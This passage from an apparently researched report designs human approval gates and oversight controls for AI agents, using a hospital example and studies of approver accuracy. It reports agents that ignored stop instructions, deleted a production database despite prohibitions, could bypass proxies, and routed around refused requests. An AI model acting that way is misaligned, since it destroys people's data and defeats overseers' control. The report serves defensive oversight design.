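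The cautious assumption about lineage also causes false alarms. If the agent opens one patient's record while preparing the weekly glove order, the monitor will treat the order as containing patient data, even if it contains only a number of boxes. The hospital can avoid many of these alarms by giving the agent a separate task for each job, or by giving it a program that returns only the number of operations planned for the week.

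### Enforcing rules outside the model

According to Yan, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions were only text for the model to interpret. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in one call, although its instructions prohibited destructive operations.

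A proxy is a program between the agent and its tools that receives every call and can pass it on, hold it or drop it. Yan built one for the Model Context Protocol that labels each tool when the agent discovers it and applies the user's rules when the agent calls it. With the rule "ask before deleting", this proxy would have held the first deletion until the researcher answered. A stop button on a proxy would also work regardless of what the model does, because the proxy can drop all further calls.

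A proxy provides no protection if the agent can bypass it. FAVA's guarantees, for example, assume that every effect passes through its gateway. If the hospital's agent knows the payment system's password and can run its own programs, it can connect to that system directly. The proxy should therefore hold the passwords and add them to a call only after the gate allows it.

The payment system can also run its own check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) suggests giving an assistant separate credentials for each context, such as one for work and one for private life. A service can then reject an action that crosses from one context to the other, such as using work documents to fill in a personal form. For the glove invoice, the hospital could issue a credential that allows one payment of $12,400 to the registered account and expires after ten minutes. If the proxy makes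 a mistake or someone steals the credential, the payment system will still refuse any other payment.

Agents can also start other agents. If the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to ask suppliers about late deliveries, the sub-agent needs to send messages but not to make payments. Its permissions should be a subset of the purchasing agent's, which the hospital can check the way Progent checks for a narrowing. The sub-agent's calls should also go through the same proxy and count towards the same totals. Otherwise, five sub-agents could each pay $8,000 into one account without reaching the limit. The lineage record has to follow the data too, because a sub-agent that receives a list of names may never have opened a patient's record itself.

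### Taking permission back

A patient who agrees to share her measurements may withdraw her consent the next day. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems learned rules from users' earlier choices but gave them no way to undo those rules.

Li and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol defines no way to revoke a permission and leaves this to the application that runs the agent. Michael and Roesner found no setting in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, that withdrew access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but if the user reopened an old session, the agent still had it. As far as the researchers could tell, the user could end the access permanently only by removing the app or, where the operating system offered the option,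 by revoking access there.

When a patient withdraws her consent, the hospital must change her entry in the consent list, and the proxy must delete any stored approval that relied on the consent and drop calls that are still waiting. The hospital must also cancel credentials that the agent and its sub-agents already hold, or make them expire within minutes. The lineage record can show which files contain her data, so that the gate also blocks a spreadsheet that the agent made before she withdrew.

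## Specifying a stricter gate for high-stakes actions

The hospital's policy requires a stricter gate for the largest payments and for any change to a supplier's bank details, but it doesn't yet define that gate. The target for a $40,000 payment is a 90 percent catch rate, but one ordinary approver may catch only 13.6 percent.

The hospital can add approvers, choose more competent ones, or require proof of their identity. It can also require evidence, impose a waiting period, limit the size of the action, and treat silence as a refusal. Each measure takes staff time or delays good actions, and each addresses a different problem. A face scan keeps an impostor from approving a payment, but it doesn't help the real finance officer recognize a forged letter.

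### A second approver

Suppose two finance officers must both approve a payment. A harmful payment then goes ahead only if both of them miss it. If each misses a share m of harmful payments and their errors are independent, both miss m². But people who read the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation k measures this tendency. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always miss the same payments. The share that both miss is

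**m² + k × m × (1 − m).**

| Each officer catches | Correlation k | Both miss | The pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| 13.6% | 0.5 | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| 75.8% | 0 | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| 75.8% | 0.5 | 15.0% | 85.0% |

The two catch rates come from studies that are not comparable, so the gap between them doesn't measure what better training or a better screen would achieve. The next section describes both studies.

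Only the pair with a 94.1 percent catch rate reaches the hospital's target. If the same two officers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the remaining loss on a $40,000 payment is $30, above the hospital's $20 ceiling. If each officer catches 13.6 percent, the hospital would need 16 officers with independent errors to reach 90 percent. It should therefore improve what one approver knows before adding another.

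A second approver also stops more good payments, because either officer can refuse. If each officer wrongly refuses 14.2 percent of good payments, the pair refuses 26.4 percent when their errors are independent and 20.3 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The hospital also pays for twice the reading time.

The formula assumes that each officer reads as carefully as she would alone. If each relies on the other and her catch rate falls from 75.8 to 60 percent, the pair catches 84 percent even if their errors are independent. The hospital can reduce both problems by hiding the first officer's answer from the second and giving them different checks. One officer could phone the supplier while the other compares the invoice with the delivery record.

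One refusal also has to end the request. If the agent could take a refused payment to the other officer and needed only one approval, a harmful payment would fail only when both refused it. Two officers who each catch 13.6 percent of harmful payments would then stop 1.8 percent.

### Competence and evidence

Adding a third finance officer to the review of a medication order doesn't help if none of the three knows which drugs are dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys. A doctor or pharmacist knows, but their time is expensive and they are often busy with patients, so the hospital should ask them to review only the requests where their knowledge could change the decision.

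Competent approvers still need the relevant facts. Hossain and colleagues propose that an approval screen quote the user's original restriction word for word and show the actual tool, item and recipient as the monitor recorded them, not as the agent paraphrased them. The screen should also show the combined effect of the pending action and earlier steps, link each claim to the events that support it, and mark any missing evidence. For the delivery file in the previous section, the records officer might read: "Your rule: no patient data without consent. This email sends the names and operation dates of three patients to the glove supplier." The tool call alone would show her only an address and a file name.

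In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky adds that the approver should be able to ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority, because a finance officer who is unsure would otherwise have to guess.

The gate can also require evidence that the agent did not supply. Before approving a change to a supplier's bank details, for example, the finance officer has to phone the supplier on the number already in the register. But she can tick a checkbox labeled "I have called the supplier" without calling. Login prompts can have a similar weakness. According to Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, NIST's digital identity guidelines for the US no longer allow prompts that ask users to compare two codes and then approve, because users may approve without comparing.

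The hospital can have the software compare the account numbers. The screen hides the letter and the new account number until the officer types in the number that the supplier reads out over the phone. If that number differs from the one in the agent's request, the gate refuses the change. The officer can't complete this version of the check without calling the supplier, which takes staff time and causes a delay when nobody answers.

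The gate also needs a maximum age for each piece of evidence, because evidence goes out of date. A phone call from last month doesn't confirm that an account number is correct today. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists expired evidence among the things that can go wrong between a decision and its execution, along with a change in the system's state or a new version of the policy.

### Proof that the agent cannot produce

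For highly sensitive decisions, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests requiring authentication instead of a yes-or-no prompt. Vivek Vuppala similarly argues in Biometric Update that an ordinary login may be enough for routine requests, but a risky one should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap. A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's phone or a small security device, and it signs only after the user touches or unlocks the device.

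Step-up authentication means asking for stronger proof of identity partway through a session. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) sets out a standard way to do it. Suppose the finance officer logged in with a password at eight in the morning. When she approves a $60,000 payment at three, the payment system can reply that her login is too weak or too old for it. She then authenticates again with her passkey, and her software repeats the request with the new proof.

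It is easy to read too much into a successful check. Gervais separates four claims that products often merge:

- A touch on a security device shows that someone was there.
- A PIN or fingerprint shows that the device recognized its enrolled user.
- A liveness test gives evidence that a face or fingerprint came from a living person at that moment.
- A deliberate confirmation of the displayed details shows that the person approved this action.

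A phone's front camera can recognize the finance officer while she is reading something else, so NIST requires a separate act, such as tapping a button, to show that she meant to log in. But the tap doesn't show that she meant to approve a particular payment.

Strong authentication takes only a few seconds, but it can lock out an officer who has lost her phone or whose face the scanner doesn't recognize. NIST requires a non-biometric option wherever a system uses biometrics. The alternative has to be about as strong as the normal route. If the help desk will register a new passkey for any caller who gives the officer's name, an impostor can register one and log in as her.

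### Waiting periods, limits and silence

A waiting period gives someone outside the gate time to notice a mistake. The hospital could hold each change of bank details for one working day and notify the supplier at the address on file before the request. A supplier that never asked for the change can then object before any money is sent. Without that notice, the hospital would probably learn nothing during the wait and would only delay payments to honest suppliers.

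Limits reduce the damage from mistakes that get through. A wrong account number could cost the hospital $50,000 over two months. If the gate allows only $2,000 into a new account until the supplier confirms that the money arrived, the loss falls by 96 percent, as much as if an approver caught 96 percent of forged requests. But honest suppliers wait longer for the rest of their money.

A rate limit restricts how many actions the agent can take in a given time. The hospital normally gets about two requests a week to change a supplier's bank details, so a limit of two changes a day would rarely delay a real one. If a burst of forged requests arrived, the limit would cap how many the agent could act on each day and keep them from exhausting the finance officer's attention. But if a bank closes and forty suppliers need new accounts in the same week, someone has to raise the limit.

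The gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Refusal is the safest default for most payments, because the hospital keeps its money and can try again. Cloudflare's *human in the loop* describes an approval step that can wait for months without keeping the agent running, but an approval given that late may rest on outdated facts. AWS recommends setting a time limit and sending the request to someone else when the usual reviewer is unavailable. The deputy needs the same authority and competence, because otherwise a forger would have a better chance of success while the finance officer is away.

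Refusing an action can also cause harm. A supplier may charge a late fee, and a patient whose drug has run out may get no treatment. A hospital may therefore want an emergency override as well, which brings new risks.

### Tying an approval to one action

The action that a person approves can differ from the one that the software executes. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing protection "consent integrity" and adapts it from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the document that the person signs. Weng sets four conditions:

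1. A trusted program outside the agent writes the approval request from the actual call.
2. The request includes every fact that matters for security.
3. The agent can neither alter the request on the screen nor answer it.
4. The approval is valid only for that exact action.

Weng built a prototype that writes the requests and ties each approval to an action. Weng assumes that the agent cannot bypass the program or access the approval screen, so nobody has yet shown that all four conditions hold together. The second condition was hard to meet for computer commands. The prototype marked 87.0 percent of 28,798 commands from normal use as impossible to inspect, which would send nearly all of them to a person. It also passed 10.0 percent of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary programs without a warning. The hospital's task is easier because a change of bank details has a few fields with fixed meanings.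 Weng did not test whether people understand an accurate request.

To meet the fourth condition, the hospital can use a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing one digit of an account number produces a completely different code. For a change of bank details, the process has five steps:

1. Ordinary software writes the action in a fixed format, with the supplier, the old and new account numbers, and the version of the rule that requires approval.
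2. It computes the fingerprint of that text.
3. The finance officer sees the same fields. Her passkey signs the fingerprint together with a one-time number and an expiry time.
4. Just before execution, the gate computes the fingerprint of the action it is about to release and compares the two.
5. If they match, the approval is still valid and the one-time number is new, the gate marks the number as used and releases the action.

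The central test is

**fingerprint(approved action) = fingerprint(action about to run).**

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft that is not an adopted standard, proposes a signed record with these parts. The draft's June version, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), gives the example of a $2.4 million wire transfer, where the text behind the fingerprint includes the policy version, the amount and the recipient's account. If the hospital did the same and then tightened its rule, approvals given under the old version would no longer match.

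European banks already tie approvals to individual payments. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation that the UK has kept, calls this "dynamic linking". The payer must be able to see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either invalidates it. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, notes that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method.

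The rule is looser for a batch of payments. The code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the wording doesn't cover how the total is divided. If the finance officer approves $50,000 for two suppliers, $10,000 could move from one to the other without changing the total or the payees. The hospital should therefore fingerprint every line of its weekly payment run.

Amount and payee aren't enough for a purchase either. Tsipursky imagines an employee approving an order for machinery before the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new shipping address. The fingerprint should include quantity and shipping address, and a change to either should trigger a new request.

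Even an identical call can have a different effect from the one approved. If the finance officer approves "pay invoice 881 to the supplier's registered account" and someone then changes the registered account, the call still matches its fingerprint but the money goes to the new account. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, an abstract for a 2026 workshop, calls this "stale consent". In tests on 1,377 actions proposed by agents in simulated settings, approving the tool, the session or the call's arguments let through unsafe, broader effects in 7.8 percent of cases.

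The abstract's alternative, EffectGuard, does a dry run of the call and asks the user to approve the resulting effect. Just before execution, it checks that the effect is still within what she approved. It blocked every unsafe effect and no harmless ones. Refusing whenever anything in the system had changed was equally safe but also blocked harmless actions. For the hospital, using EffectGuard means putting the account number itself in the approval instead of a reference to the register.

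Some conditions must also hold when the action runs. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, an approval to publish a makeup quiz has two preconditions: the quiz is unpublished, and no student has attempted it. The hospital could similarly require that an invoice is still unpaid.

An approval should work only once. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that, before letting an action run, records in a ledger that its permission has been used. A lost connection makes this harder because the agent may not know whether a payment went through and may send it again. Vuppala proposes answering an identical retry with the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

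An expiry time on an approval limits how long the facts behind it can change before the agent acts. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example for one narrow action. Approval for a change of bank details with a one-day waiting period needs to last longer, so the gate should repeat its checks when the wait ends.

The identity company iProov combined several of these elements in the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), which it published as an open experiment in September 2026. HAPS lets organizations choose which actions need approval and how people prove their presence. In October, iProov launched a service based on it. The service shows a named approver the exact action, checks the approver's face and issues a signed, single-use credential. If the amount or destination changes, the credential no longer matches and the gate blocks the action. This description comes from iProov,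 which sells the service. Like any face check, the service can establish who approved a payment but not whether the approver noticed that the letter was forged.

### Payment mandates

When the hospital's agent buys from an outside seller, the seller and the payment provider also need to know what the hospital approved. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's specification for purchases by agents, gives both parties signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment provider that the agent may pay for it. The seller signs the basket, and both mandates are tied to the basket's fingerprint, so they don't match a basket with a different price.

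If the buyer is present, she sees the final basket and signs on a "trusted surface", an interface that must not rely on a language model. If she is absent, she signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. The seller and the payment provider use ordinary software to check those mandates against her limits.

The limits are a signed standing rule. Gervais recommends that records distinguish an action that someone has just confirmed from one that ran under an earlier rule. Otherwise, a glove order could appear in the log as "approved by the finance officer" when she had only signed a monthly budget.

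AP2 recommends giving advance limits the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The agent must not present the same limits again until it receives a rejection of its previous attempt. This rule is meant to prevent several purchases under one approval, but a faulty agent might break it, so the hospital should ask its payment provider to keep a separate record of used mandates. Groups at FIDO, the industry alliance that develops passkeys, will continue work on the standard.

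For routine glove orders, the hospital could sign limits in advance and require the finance officer's presence only for large purchases. But a change of bank details needs other safeguards, because she can't tell from a mandate whether an account number in a letter belongs to the glove supplier.

### Two specifications for the hospital

The hospital's agent can request a change of bank details or propose a change to a medication order. In both cases, the gate ties the approvals to one action, as described above, and one refusal ends the request. A separate program carries out the approved change, and the agent never holds that program's password.

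| Element | Supplier's bank details | Medication order |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One new account for one registered supplier | One substitute drug for one patient |
| Automatic refusal | The account appeared in an earlier refused request | The record shows an allergy or a dangerous interaction |
| First approver | The finance officer | The prescribing doctor |
| Second approver | A finance colleague who did not give the agent the task | A pharmacist |
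| Outside confirmation | The supplier reads out the account number in a same-day call to its registered phone number | The patient agrees, unless her earlier consent covers the substitute |
| Facts on the screen | Old and new account, source of the request, payments due within 30 days | Both drugs and doses, other drugs, kidney function from the past 48 hours, reason for the shortage |
| Proof of identity | Passkey with a fingerprint or PIN | Security key on the staff badge, with a PIN |
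| Waiting period | One working day after both approvals, with notice to the supplier's previous contact | None |
| Limits | Two changes a day, and $2,000 to the new account until the supplier confirms receipt | One order per request, with no bulk approval |
| Approval expires | After two working days | After 30 minutes |
| New request needed if | The account or the supplier's contact details change | The drug, dose, other prescriptions or test results change |
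| Nobody answers | Refuse after two working days and keep the old account | Ask the on-call doctor after 15 minutes, and have the pharmacist phone the ward after 30 |

**Approvers.** The two finance employees have similar knowledge, so the second adds little protection against a convincing forgery. She is there mainly in case the first is dishonest or someone has taken over the first employee's account. The doctor knows why the patient needs the drug, and the pharmacist is more likely to know how the substitute interacts with other drugs, so they should be less likely to make the same mistake.

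**Automatic refusal, confirmation and limits.** If one request in 50 for new bank details is forged and each forgery would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per request. A phone call that catches 95 percent of forgeries reduces it to $50, which is above the hospital's $20 ceiling. Adding a second approver who catches 13.6 percent of the remaining forgeries would reduce it only to about $43. Adding the $2,000 limit to the phone call instead reduces it to $2, provided that a forger can't fake the supplier's confirmation.

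A spending limit can't make a wrong drug safe, so the hospital limits the probability of harm. Suppose one proposed substitute in 100 is unsafe, and the hospital accepts at most one unsafe change per 10,000 proposals. The two approvers then have to catch 99 percent of unsafe proposals. If each catches 90 percent, together they catch 99 percent only if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 94.5 percent, and 5.5 unsafe changes per 10,000 proposals go through. To meet the hospital's limit, the automatic refusals would then have to remove enough unsafe proposals that only about one in 550 reaching the approvers is unsafe.

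The patient's agreement doesn't count towards that 99 percent. A supplier knows its own account number, so its answer is evidence that the change is correct. The patient may not know whether the substitute is safe, and the hospital asks her because she has the right to accept or refuse the treatment.

Finance staff can prove their identity with the fingerprint reader on a phone. On a ward, gloves and masks interfere with fingerprint and face readers, so the doctor uses the security key on her badge and types a PIN.

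**Waiting and expiry.** A supplier can usually wait a day for new bank details to take effect, and the delay gives it a chance to object. If a patient needs a blood thinner tonight, waiting a day may harm her more than taking an imperfect substitute. Her condition can also change within hours, so the doctor's approval expires after 30 minutes, or sooner if a new test result arrives.

If nobody answers a request to change a supplier's bank details, the old account stays in place, and at worst the hospital pays an honest supplier late. An unanswered request to change a medication order also leaves the order unchanged, but the pharmacy may have run out of the drug on that order, so the pharmacist has to phone the ward before the patient misses a dose.

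## How well people judge approval requests

The hospital's payment limits depend on what share of harmful requests its approvers catch. The calculations so far have used catch rates of 13.6 and 75.8 percent, from two studies with different participants, tasks and screens. To predict how well its own finance officer will do, the hospital needs to know why the two rates differ so much.

### Permission screens on early Android phones

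Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people read the list of permissions that Android phones used to show before users installed an app. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others, who didn't know the study was about security, install apps on their own phones. Each of the 25 looked for a coupon app and, after passing the permissions page, had to describe what was on it.

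Of the 24 people in the final count, four had looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but hadn't looked, and ten had never noticed it. In the survey, nearly the same share, 17.5 percent, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

Many users also misunderstood the permissions. Only 8 of 302 respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it was for phone calls.

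Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it and had stopped. About 90 percent of apps showed such a list, and one woman had stopped worrying about her location because so many apps asked for access to it. Felt and colleagues suggested warning fatigue as a possible reason, but three people are too few to establish it.

An agent's request should be easier to judge than an Android permission list, because it concerns one action that is about to happen. Three experiments published in 2026 measured how well people judge such requests.

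### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

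The company also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, which the next section describes. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent) and the reviewer stopped 937 (89 percent). The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught almost nothing that the reviewer missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

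Anthropic tested its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own files are at risk. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people might catch even fewer subtle ones. Anthropic also didn't report how often either side of this comparison wrongly refused commands, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

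Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been doing different work or clicking faster from the start. Still, this is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than three people's recollections. It also shows that fatigue is only part of the problem, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

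### Commands, plans and switched-off prompts

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if one command in 200 is dangerous, someone who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.5 percent.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the agent's intended actions in words the user can compare with what she wanted, while a command may be code she can't interpret. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is some evidence that they read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

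Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. Five percent of users allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

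*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

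### Choosing "ask" in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of requests and let people decide when they aren't in a hurry. Yan tested such rules with 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions over one day of email, a trip to the airport and evening tasks. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

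One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 decided on ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group with the model blocked 53.9 percent, but its advantage over the standing-rules group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

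The rules blocked so little overreach because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which meant they still had to judge most of the overreach when it came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing that the tasks required, but participants couldn't know that when they set the rule.

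The people with standing rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that decided on everything. Part of this difference could arise because some people who might have refused a request never received it. Someone who chose "never" for spending, for example, wasn't asked about the lounge pass. But the 39.6 percent already includes everything that "never" rules blocked, so this can't explain the overall result. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already been careful, but this is only a guess because the study didn't collect their reasons.

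Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and a rule for all spending is much coarser than the hospital's rules. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rule group after random assignment had ended. Among the people originally assigned, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

Some overreach is harmless. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a call many users would welcome. The group blocked 67.6 percent of the overreach other than that call. It also refused 5.9 percent of the actions that the tasks required.

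Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". An "ask" rule therefore protects the hospital only as well as the person answering judges the requests. The hospital's rule against sending patient data without consent doesn't have this weakness, because the gate denies the action without asking the records officer.

### What the approver sees

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's proposed actions. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the proposed actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it made from raw invoice data.

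The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, each with a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Good actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
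| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that sending it would give the auditor that file. It didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to check it against the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of linking those facts is uncertain. Compared with the log, the linked screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

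A summary can also mislead reviewers if the software that produces it makes a mistake. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether reviewers notice these mistakes.

The 75.8 percent catch rate came from the linked screen. Better information can't account for the whole gap between that rate and Anthropic's 13.6 percent, because even the group with the plain description caught 45.0 percent. The volunteers only had to review requests, and half of what they saw was unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The hospital's finance officer is similar to the testers, since she has other work and most payments are fine.

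She would also find it hard to keep refusing as often as the volunteers did. Suppose she reviews 1,000 payments and five are harmful. At the rates for the linked screen, she would stop about four of the five and wrongly refuse 141 good ones. Suppliers and colleagues would complain about nearly every refusal, and she would probably start to refuse fewer payments. She would then catch a smaller share of the harmful payments, unless she got better at telling them from good ones.

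### What programmers say about their own habits

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Participation was voluntary and the answers are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

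People may also misjudge how well they check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people supervising agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Yan's participants also felt in control under all three designs. So the hospital can't find out whether its approval screen works by asking the finance officer how confident she is.

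The survey is more useful for learning what makes people pay attention. About 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write or delete data or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Closer attention helps only if the request looks risky or unexpected, and a forged change of bank details may not.

A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they wouldn't read anything with three hours left before a deadline. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent.

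### What a request should show

The hospital could ask its finance officer to approve "Update supplier record 4471". Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that she would catch more forgeries if the request gave her the relevant facts:

> Change the glove supplier's account for our payments from the one ending in 2210 to the one ending in 8834. The request came in a letter on Monday, and the supplier has not confirmed it by phone. We owe this supplier $12,400 on Friday. If the new account is wrong, we may not get the money back.

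This version starts with the effect on the hospital's money. The Android study suggests avoiding broad headings such as "Supplier maintenance", because people may judge the request by its heading and misunderstand what it allows.

The request also includes the missing phone call. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can check many things and still miss the decisive one, so the screen should point to that one. For a medication order, the decisive fact might be that the kidney test is three weeks old.

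Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests show whether an action can be undone and how. A request to delete a file should show whether a backup exists. The finance officer can then spend more time on requests for actions that can't be undone. The software has to verify that the backup exists, because a false assurance would make her less careful about a permanent deletion.

The choices for refusing a request need as much thought as those for approving it. One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose separate choices for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the finance officer refuses a payment because the amount is wrong, the agent may correct it and ask again. If she suspects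 fraud, she needs a button that makes the gate block every payment to that account, whichever tool or invoice the agent uses.

### When to ask

Asking the user to check every step wastes their time, but if an agent asks only at the end, it may have built ten steps on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to put checks between these extremes. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

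If each step succeeds with probability s, the chance that n steps in a row are all correct is

**sⁿ.**

In a 12-step image-editing task with a 91 percent success rate per step, the chance of completing every step correctly is about 32 percent (0.91¹²). A user who checks only at the end would find a mistake about two times in three and might have to search all 12 steps for it.

For each possible next check, the model adds up the expected time:

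**time to check + P(no mistake) × time to finish from here + P(mistake) × (time to find, correct and redo it + time to finish from there)**

The time after a mistake depends on which step went wrong first, so the model averages over the steps where the first mistake could have happened. It works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that minimizes total time.

In a test with 48 participants and three simulated tasks, this schedule reduced the average time per task by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, compared with checking only at the end. It saved about 29 percent of the time when the agent made its mistake early and about 2 percent when the mistake came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent longer when the mistake came late. Of the participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

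The hospital can use this kind of schedule while the agent prepares a payment run. An early check could catch a wrong supplier list before the agent matches hundreds of invoices to it. But the model includes only time, and it assumes that people notice a mistake when they check and that the agent can redo the step. It also places each check after the agent has acted. To stop a payment to a forger, someone has to check it beforehand, however reliable the agent usually is. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

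*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before the agent does anything consequential, and asking again when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. People seem to engage with plans more than with single commands, so the hospital could show its finance officer the plan for Tuesday's payments. Her approval of the plan can't cover a change of bank details that the agent finds in a letter an hour later, so the agent needs to ask her about that change separately.

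Requests that aren't urgent can wait until the officer has time to read them. If an invoice is due on Friday, the gate can hold a payment request from Tuesday afternoon until Wednesday morning. It should show her the requests with the largest possible losses first, before she gets tired. Medication orders are usually too urgent to hold.

### How many requests are too many

None of these studies found a number of requests that people can safely handle. The hospital can instead start from the catch rate that each payment requires. Under its earlier assumptions, one payment in 200 is harmful and the expected loss that remains after approval must not exceed $20. The largest payment that one approver can handle is then

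**$20 ÷ (0.005 × the share of harmful payments she misses).**

The results from the four screens give limits of about $7,300 for the plain description, $9,200 with the exact details, $12,300 with the log, and $16,600 with the linked statement. The hospital's draft policy sends payments of up to $40,000 to the finance officer alone. That limit is too high even if she does as well as the volunteers did with the best screen. Until the hospital has measured her catch rate, the stricter gate should start well below $40,000.

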